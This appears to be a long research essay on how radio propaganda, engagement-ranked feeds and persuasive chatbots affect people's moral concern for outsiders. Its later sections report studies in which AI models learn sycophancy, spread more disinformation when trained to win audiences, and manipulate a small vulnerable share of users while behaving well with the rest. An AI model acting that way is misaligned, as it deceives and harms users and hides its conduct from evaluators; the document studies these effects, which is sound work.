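In Germany, the same radio network carried opposite messages within a few years. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in signal strength to estimate the effect of each message. Radio avoided politics until 1929, when the democratic government began using it to defend itself and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The Nazis took control of the network after Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933. Their officials spoke on the radio 28 times in the five weeks before the election that March, compared with 4 times in the previous ten years.

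Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled broadcasting and increased it afterward. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in 1930 instead of the actual 18.2 percent, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. The effect changed direction when the content did, which a constant difference in Nazi support between places with good and poor reception wouldn't explain.

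Votes are weak evidence about moral concern, because many Germans supported the Nazis for economic reasons. Adena and colleagues also looked at how many Jews the authorities deported from each city before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and how many antisemitic letters residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. The signal had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because the party itself organized them.

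The effect of radio differed sharply between cities. During the Black Death, in the mid-fourteenth century, people in many German cities massacred their Jewish neighbors. Adena and colleagues used these massacres as a sign of deep-rooted antisemitism. In those cities, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, a stronger signal went with 28 percent *fewer* deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. Radio was also more effective where land ownership had been very unequal, and Adena and colleagues take that inequality as a sign of anxiety during the Depression.

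Adena and colleagues argue that coordination can't explain the reversal. Learning that the state would tolerate denunciations might encourage people who wanted to denounce someone, but it shouldn't make others less willing to. They conclude that the broadcasts persuaded some listeners and repelled others. Their argument is convincing for the letters, but they also mention another possible cause for the drop in deportations. Listeners who were already sympathetic may have realized how much danger their Jewish neighbors were in and hidden them. In that case, the broadcasts would have changed what these listeners knew about the regime, not their concern.

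The acts were also rare. The average city sent fewer than two letters, so 22 percent more means about two extra letters for every five cities. Radio could have produced these by stirring up a few fanatics without changing how anyone else felt. Researchers would have to survey a sample of the whole population to find out whether it had changed.

### What Nazi schools left behind

The economists Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys taken more than half a century after the Nazi regime fell. In 1996 and 2006, the German Social Survey asked representative samples about their attitudes toward Jews. One question, which Voigtländer and Voth quote in a summary of the study, was "Are Jews trying to exploit their victim status for financial gain?"

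Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were more antisemitic than those born later, but also more than those born earlier, so old age can't explain the difference. The average views about Jews among people born in the 1920s and 1930s were much more negative, so the difference didn't come only from a few extremists. The gap was widest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

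Young people met the regime's ideology through schools, the Hitler Youth, radio, print and film (Voth 2015, *Brainwashing for the long run*). Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling probably had the most influence, and radio and cinema less. This is consistent with the findings on denunciations and letters, because radio may have moved adults to act at the time without leaving an effect that surveys could detect fifty years later.

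The generation that went to Nazi schools was most hostile to Jews in the districts where antisemitic parties had once done well. Schooling that built on what children heard at home explains this pattern better than the bombing, defeat and hunger they also lived through while young. Those hardships could have embittered them, but it is hard to see why they would have made people more hostile to Jews in those districts than elsewhere.

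This is the strongest evidence that propaganda can narrow concern across a whole generation. By 1996 nobody was organizing attacks, and German public life strongly condemned antisemitism, so coordination and perceived norms can't explain the survey answers. But the questions only partly measure moral concern, since someone can believe an ugly stereotype about Jews and still be horrified at the thought of harming a Jewish person.

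The effect also faded slowly. If it had shrunk by 5 percent a year after 1945, only about 7 percent of it would have been left in 1996, so it must have been enormous to begin with or something sustained it. Families and neighbors may have helped sustain it. According to History News Network, younger residents of the same areas were also more antisemitic than the areas' earlier voting would predict.

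### A radio drama about reconciliation

Radio has also been used to widen concern in Rwanda, where the station RTLM had earlier called for murder. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) describes a yearlong experiment there. One group listened to a soap opera about two fictional communities, with messages about reducing prejudice and violence and recovering from trauma. A comparison group listened to a soap opera about health. Because both groups followed a drama for a year, the differences between them came from the content rather than from listening to the radio.

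The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought was normal or expected in their society on matters such as marriage between groups, trust and open disagreement. It also changed their behavior, but did little to change their personal beliefs. A listener might still have doubted that marriage between groups was a good idea but stopped objecting aloud because they had come to think other people accepted it. Paluck found that emotion and group discussion played a part, and concluded that efforts to reduce conflict should prioritize communicating norms over changing beliefs.

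If hostile broadcasts work the same way, much of the cruelty that follows them may come from people who have misjudged what their neighbors want, and correcting that mistake could quickly restore decent conduct. The experiment doesn't show that hostile broadcasts do work this way, though. Rwanda's government in the 2000s was promoting reconciliation, as the drama was.

### What a persuasive AI would share with radio and schools

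Propaganda worked best on people who already leaned toward its message. German radio broadcast the same message to everyone, so it could stir up hostility in one city and put people off in another. A chatbot can adapt to each user. If a government instructed it to turn people against refugees, it could talk to one user about crime and another about rents, and avoid the subject with anyone likely to be repelled. That would remove one of the main limits on radio, provided that tailored arguments can persuade people who start out opposed.

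The propagandists also faced little competition. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had closed every independent newspaper, and they later prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. In Rwanda other stations were on the air, but few people in the countryside read newspapers. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was roughly half as strong where the share of household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, perhaps because literate people could check what they heard. Someone in an open society can check a chatbot's claims against a rival chatbot or a newspaper. That protection weakens if all the popular models share the same bias, and it disappears in a country that permits only one model.

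Nazi schools taught children in classrooms for years, where teachers graded them and classmates watched them. A chatbot that a ministry of education assigned to every pupil as a tutor would share most of these conditions and could continue the lessons at home, whereas a chatbot that adults consult by choice would share very few of them. The evidence for lasting change in adults is also much weaker, because none of these studies measured adult listeners again long after the broadcasts had stopped.

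It is hard to say how much repetition mattered. Schools repeated their message for years, but antisemitic content on German radio was scarce in 1933 and 1934, prominent in September 1935, and then mostly scarce again until late 1938. RTLM began broadcasting only nine months before the Rwandan genocide. An AI model could repeat a slant in billions of conversations, though most would be about topics such as recipes or spreadsheets, where the slant would not come up.

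State backing is the hardest of these conditions for an AI to reproduce by itself. Hutus had reason to believe RTLM when it indicated that killers would go unpunished, because the government and the army supported the station. A company's chatbot can't credibly promise impunity. People talking to it privately also don't learn what their neighbors have heard, which they need to know before they act together. A persuasive AI would therefore probably be worse than radio at assembling a mob, unless a government ran it and everyone knew what it was telling people.

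A chatbot could still affect perceived norms. People who ask it what others in their country think may have no easy way to check the answer. If millions of users read in its answers that hardly anyone wanted to admit refugees, those who did want to admit them might be discouraged from speaking up, even if nobody changed their mind about refugees.

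## Whether optimizing for engagement or approval favors hostility to outsiders

RTLM and Nazi radio spread hostility because the people who ran them wanted to. A social media feed could spread it without anyone at the company intending to, if hostile posts get the reactions that the feed's designers try to maximize.

### How a feed chooses what to show

When someone opens a feed, the software gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and from others that might interest them. A model trained on past behavior estimates how likely the person is to like each post, repost it, reply to it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen for that reaction and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, and the person's reactions become data for the next round of training.

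*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts using predictions of ten reactions, including replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Documentation that Twitter published that spring gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. The table applies these weights to the two posts about an asylum seekers' hostel from the earlier example, using invented probabilities for each reaction.

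| | Weight | "Hostel resident robs shop" | "Hostel residents start football team" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 4% | 12% |
| Chance of a repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 13.5 | 5% | 1% |
| Total score | | 0.715 | 0.215 |
| Do readers want more posts like this? (−1 = no, 1 = yes) | not used | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The post about the robbery scores more than three times as high as the one about the football team, almost entirely because people reply to it. Some of them may be replying to object. Readers say they prefer the football post, but the score doesn't include that preference.

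Such a formula doesn't always rank hostile posts first. Twitter's formula also gave a weight of −74 to the chance that a reader would block or mute the author or ask to see fewer posts like it. If that chance were 1 percent for the post about the robbery, its score would fall to −0.025 and the post about the football team would come first. The outcome depends on the weights, and on whether people who dislike a post use these options or just argue with it. As Milli and colleagues point out, platforms rarely learn what users say they want.

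Reactions affect later rankings, so small differences can grow. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that a personalized ranking that also rewarded engagement polarized its audience and led people to more ideologically extreme content.

### What people share and what they say they want

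Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as "leftist" on a conservative account or a Republican politician's name on a liberal one. Each such word was associated with 67 percent higher odds of a post being shared, controlling for the account's follower count and several other features. The figure was 41 percent for news outlets and 99 percent for members of Congress. Words about the account's own side had no reliable effect.

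Posts about the other side also drew many more "angry" reactions. But word counts can identify whom a post is about and still can't show whether it is hostile. One of the most widely shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that the House had impeached President Trump, major news that people would have shared anyway. The study is also correlational. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) set out to fill that gap with 43,932 headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*. They found that negative language and references to group identity each contribute separately to news consumption.

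None of this evidence separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' own choices, since people who enjoy angry posts can follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then judged all the posts in random order.

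The posts chosen by Twitter's ranking expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents than the newest posts did (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). The ranking also showed people hostile political posts from accounts they didn't follow. Readers liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the newest political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations.

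One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want, which Milli and colleagues simulated by picking the ten posts that each user had rated highest. These posts were less angry and less hostile, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People apparently object to hostility mainly when they are its target, so a feed built on approval might do little for outsiders, who seldom give the ratings.

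The simulation chose from only about twenty posts per person, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them, so friendly posts from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated posts in favor of those without hostility, the selected posts contained far fewer attacks on opponents.

Political opponents may also be a special case. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion instead of party. In that research, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may be ashamed to prefer their own race but not their own party. If so, ranking by stated preference could help some outsiders and not others.

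### Experiments that changed the feed

Even if ranking favors hostile posts, readers may not become more hostile. Most experiments on this question measure *affective polarization*, which is how much more people dislike the opposing party's supporters than their own. Respondents usually rate how warmly they feel toward each party on a scale from 0 to 100.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the amount of hostility in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts lower in some participants' feeds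 and added extra ones to others' feeds. A week later, participants who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), rounds both differences to two points.

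In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, who co-led the research, calls the shift comparable to three years of change in the United States. The comparison holds only if the shift lasts, but the final survey came a day after the experiment ended. Participants' anger while scrolling also rose and fell with the number of flagged posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The estimates are also imprecise, with plausible values for the warming ranging from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

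Larger experiments during the 2020 election had found no such effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their affective polarization did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. They found no effect on affective polarization or seven other attitudes, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

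In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the platform's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' political opinions to the right. Users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their affective polarization didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these opinions.

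Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest test. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another inserted news from reliable outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points.

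| Experiment | What changed | Length | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | One-third less from like-minded sources (Facebook) | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or added (X) | 1 week | Other party about 2 points warmer or colder |
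| Gauthier and colleagues | Platform's ranking switched on or off (X) | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five friendlier rankings (Facebook, X, Reddit) | up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 points narrower |

### Why the results differ

The experiments that changed people's feelings did so by altering how hostile or constructive the posts were, whereas the 2020 experiments altered the posts' order or source, which affects hostility only indirectly. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed showed Facebook users less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other. Meta, which owns Facebook, also made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, so the comparison feed wasn't Facebook's usual one.

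Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for why experiments that switched a ranking off found no effect. Switching it off doesn't undo what it has already done. X's ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts in the chronological feed. But only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed, mostly by choice, and they may have been easier to influence in ways the survey didn't capture.

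The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham concludes that the changes to Facebook's ranking in 2020 moved affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations over six weeks. The effect that Stray and colleagues found is small enough to be consistent with that limit. Cunningham argues that the 2020 experiments were too small to test whether social media has substantially polarized the United States, though he sees other reasons to doubt that it has. Affective polarization there has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. A feed that added 0.03 every six weeks would produce that whole increase in under five years if none of the effect faded. These experiments can't show how quickly such effects fade, because none of them followed people after their feeds went back to normal.

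They also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. A senator who gets more shares by attacking opponents still has that incentive when 9,000 people install a browser extension. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, since politicians and journalists might then write differently, which is plausible but has not been tested.

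The experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that hostility keeps people on a platform. The friendlier rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more than milder ones. But Rathje and colleagues mention a New York Times report that engagement fell when Facebook tested ranking posts lower if users had rated them "bad for the world", and that the company decided against the change. Some platforms could probably show less hostility with little or no loss of engagement, and others would lose a little.

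### Disliking a party and ceasing to care about people

People can dislike an opposing party without losing moral concern for its members. A Democrat whose warmth toward Republicans falls from 30 to 28 would almost certainly still call an ambulance for one and still think it wrong to let a Republican's children go hungry. She may dislike Republicans because she thinks their policies hurt people she cares about.

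The rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced dislike of the other party but had no detectable effect on two measures closer to moral concern, empathy for that party and support for violence against it. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Since dislike fell without a detectable change in empathy, a similarly small rise in dislike could presumably also leave empathy unchanged.

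None of these experiments used the Moral Expansiveness Scale or asked how much foreigners, prisoners or animals matter. The opinions that shifted on X come closest, because immigration and the war in Ukraine involve people far from most Americans' inner circle. But someone can want less immigration, or less aid to Ukraine, without thinking that a migrant's or a Ukrainian's life counts for less. On moral circles, the feed experiments show mainly that ranking can slightly change how people feel about a rival group whose supporters make up almost half the country and are well represented online, and they leave out groups that have few people to speak for them.

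### Attacks on refugees in Germany and the Rohingya in Myanmar

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017, after more than a million people had sought asylum there. They measured hostility weekly, using posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party. When these posts became more common, attacks increased more in towns with heavy Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns with less. The link weakened or vanished when Facebook or the local internet had an outage.

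The outages are the most persuasive evidence, because technical faults are unrelated to how a town feels about refugees. They suggest that Facebook helped spread the impulse to attack, rather than only reflecting violence that towns were already prone to. But Müller and Schwarz had to estimate local Facebook use from indirect signs, such as how many residents followed the page of the chocolate spread Nutella. They also couldn't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of its other features, and people could also encourage each other to attack in a chronological feed or a private group. Very few people commit attacks, and an attacker who already hated refugees may have learned from Facebook only that others would approve, in which case it helped coordinate violence without changing the attacker's values.

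In Myanmar the harm was far greater, but the evidence about Facebook's part in it is weaker. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. Facebook admitted that year that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. In 2022 Amnesty International argued that the company's ranking had itself amplified the hatred.

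Nobody has compared similar Burmese towns with and without Facebook, so there is no estimate of Facebook's effect like the one for radio in Rwanda. The persecution also began before Facebook became popular in Myanmar. A 1982 law had denied most Rohingya citizenship, and mobs killed many of them in 2012, when few people in the country were online. Soldiers carried out most of the violence in 2017, and military officers secretly ran some of the hateful pages, so part of what spread was ordinary state propaganda. Ranking posts by reactions could have spread it further without the army paying for the extra reach. We don't know how much further the ranking spread it, or whether this made Buddhist readers care less about Rohingya than they already did.

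### Text written to win votes and readers

A language model can write new posts and improve them by trial and error, while a feed can only choose among existing ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what a language model learns when it competes for an audience. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, the biographies of real political candidates and had them write campaign statements. Another model simulated twenty voters with different personalities, who compared two statements at a time, gave their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model to produce more text like the winning statements. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the voters' thoughts. El and Zou repeated the procedure with product advertisements and social media posts about news stories.

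A trained model won between 52.4 and 54.9 percent of the election contests against its untrained version. A separate model checked the texts for undesirable content.

| Share of texts flagged | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and voters' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric, Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Populist rhetoric, Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
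| Disinformation in campaigns, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The "188.6% more disinformation" in the abstract refers to Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, which is less dramatic in absolute terms. Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training and also won more often. The abstract also pairs Llama's vote gain with Qwen's larger increase in populism. Llama gained the most votes, and its rate of populism rose from 23 to 25 percent.

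Still, populist rhetoric rose in all four comparisons, though nobody had asked for it. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", and the trained versions added that the "radical progressive left" was attacking it. We would expect this if hostility to opponents wins votes, but the voters were simulated, and they may respond to hostile rhetoric more or less favorably than real voters do. El and Zou tested only the advertisements on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's text in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. The enemies in the campaign statements were also political opponents, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would produce hostility to foreigners.

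News could change in a similar way. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had a language model rate 13,508 New York Times articles and found that the more engaging ones were also more politically slanted, even among articles on the same topics. The slant increased when they asked the model to rewrite the articles to be more engaging, and decreased when they asked for less engaging versions. They call this polarization, but they measured how strongly an article leans left or right, not how hostile it is to outsiders. An article about refugees that leans further left might well increase readers' concern for them.

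The proposed remedy is to train a model for both engagement and low slant. A publisher chooses how much weight to give slant relative to engagement, and training rewards text that does well on the weighted combination. The resulting model made articles more engaging without significantly increasing their slant, partly by avoiding provocative language and giving more balanced perspectives. These changes affected slant much more than engagement, so the association between the two isn't fixed. But a company that measures only engagement will have no reason to notice other changes, such as an increase in slant.

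### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots learn from approval more directly than feeds do. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind they choose. Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. If users who complain about immigrants choose the answer that agrees with them 55 times in 100, training can push the chatbot toward agreeing with such users nearly always, because the agreeing answer is the more likely choice in every such conversation.

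In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the existing signal that limited flattery.

Flattery can affect how people treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, including in some cases of deception or manipulation. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the quarrel. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more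 and were more willing to use it again.

Here the system earns approval by siding with the user against someone outside the conversation, who can't give a thumbs-down, much like the asylum seekers in a post about their hostel. But most of the quarrels were with people close to the user, and someone who won't apologize to a sister may love her as much as ever. The experiments measured intentions soon after the conversation. They didn't test whether months of flattery would make people care less about others or affect how they see groups they have never met.

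### Raising the score by changing the user

The system could also score better by changing people's tastes, rather than only satisfying the ones they already have. Suppose a feed shows a woman one political post a day. She clicks on 40 percent of calm posts and 30 percent of hostile ones, but after ten days of hostile posts she would click on 70 percent of them. A system that maximizes each day's clicks will show her calm posts and get about 12 clicks in a 30-day month. One that maximizes the month's clicks will show her hostile posts throughout and get about 17 (3 in the first ten days and 14 in the next twenty). It gets the extra clicks by giving her a taste for hostile posts, even though no one designed it to influence her.

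A system meant to maximize only its next reward may still learn to change its own future inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in simulations where an outer round of training kept the versions that did best over a longer period. Companies select in a similar way when they try several versions of a feed and keep the one whose users return most often.

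The same incentive can apply to chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else, so a survey of average users could miss the manipulation.

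These results come from simulations, and there is no good evidence that a real feed has learned to reshape its users because doing so raised its score. X's ranking did change whom people followed, with lasting effects on what they saw, but that could have been a by-product of showing them popular posts. The theory also doesn't imply that tastes will move toward hostility. They do in the example because its numbers assume that hostile tastes produce more clicks. If the woman could instead learn to click on 80 percent of posts about gardening, the system would shift her tastes toward gardening. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that feeds may push people toward extremes because people with extreme political views click more predictably. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who care about fewer beings are also easier to please.

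Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a feed would change its users' preferences before releasing it, and penalizing it for moving those preferences away from what they would have been under some harmless alternative. In simulations this reduced the shifts. But someone has to choose the harmless alternative, and that choice affects which changes in moral concern are penalized. If people would otherwise have kept caring little about refugees, a feed that taught them to care more would incur the same kind of penalty as one that taught them to care less.

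## Whether conversations with AI change moral judgments, and in which direction

AI systems can also change people's minds when instructed to. Many researchers have tested this with chatbots, mostly on political opinions. A few experiments concern moral judgments, and hardly any concern how people regard outsiders.

### Persuading with facts

The largest experiments are three by the AI Security Institute, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Some then chatted by text for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points.

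Model size and personal data mattered less than many people fear. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and giving it information about the user, such as age, party and existing opinion, added about 0.4. The small effect of personal data weakens one reason to expect AI to be more persuasive than radio, which had to send everyone the same message. But even without personal data, a model could read what people wrote and answer their objections. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

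Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 percent. In the more successful method, a second model learned from past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model.

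Instructions also mattered. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive, as did *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on average. But the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

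If the same holds for attitudes toward outsiders, the most effective chatbot for turning people against refugees would cite many figures on crime and rents, some of them wrong. Much of the change would be in people's beliefs about refugees, so it might not count as a contraction of moral concern under C. S. Lewis's mousetrap test.

### Rules and outcomes

Moral judgments might be harder to move than political opinions, because people tie them closely to who they are and distrust anyone who tries to change them. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with 124 people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version argued from deontology, which judges acts by whether they follow moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being.

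Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone. Ten dilemmas described a harm that would do more good than bad, such as killing one person to save several. The other ten described a similar harm whose benefits didn't outweigh it. Someone who looks only at results would accept the first ten harms and reject the other ten, while someone with a strict rule against harm would reject all 20.

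A scoring method called *process dissociation* uses this difference to estimate both tendencies. The outcome score, U, is the share of wasteful harms a person rejects minus the share of worthwhile harms they reject. The rule score, D, is the share of worthwhile harms they reject divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine of ten wasteful harms and five of ten worthwhile ones has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

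The two groups began with nearly the same scores, and each chatbot raised the score for the view it argued for. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without adopting a principle. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence of a broader effect. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, ranging from mandatory vaccination to the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot raised rule scores, and participants with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for each policy. This link is only a correlation, and the outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect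 on any policy.

Neither principle determines whose interests count. A utilitarian can add up the welfare of all animals or only that of fellow citizens, and a rule against killing can cover foreigners or leave them out. One of the policies was about methods of interrogating terrorists, who rank near the bottom of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, and people with higher rule scores supported it less. This probably doesn't reflect concern for terrorists, since the same people also showed less support for abortion rights and compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues think attachment to rules made people wary of endorsing any new policy that might be wrong.

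### Stricter and more lenient ratings

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the misdeed again. For four of the misdeeds, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

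| | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, so *regression to the mean* could have produced similar changes. A rating depends partly on a stable opinion and partly on chance factors such as mood. People who give a 9 are more likely than others to have rated high by chance, so their next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody talks to them. Very low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason.

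The steady average after unrelated chats doesn't rule this out, because high ratings may drift down while low ones drift up. Teng and colleagues therefore split those ratings at 5. Neither half changed significantly within the session, whereas ratings of the misdeeds the chatbot had argued about did. Over the next two weeks, however, high ratings also fell for misdeeds no chatbot had discussed.

Regression to the mean therefore probably explains little of the immediate change, but it may explain part of the change that remained two weeks later, including the apparent growth of the effect. The immediate comparison still has a weakness, because people who chatted about cats could repeat the rating they had just given, while five minutes of talk about the misdeed would have made them reconsider it. Reconsidering could have moved extreme ratings toward the middle even if the chatbot had taken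 no side. Separating persuasion from this movement would have required the chatbot to push some of the high ratings higher.

The ratings also don't measure who receives moral concern. Someone who becomes more lenient about a teacher hitting a pupil with a ruler may care less about the pupil's pain, or may just think better of the teacher's motives.

### A chatbot that stressed common ground or differences

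Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, came closest to testing whether AI can move a group of people toward or away from the center of the moral circle. They started from a theory that people start to favor outsiders they come to see as part of their own group. In the study, 658 White Americans with no Latin American background each had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o.

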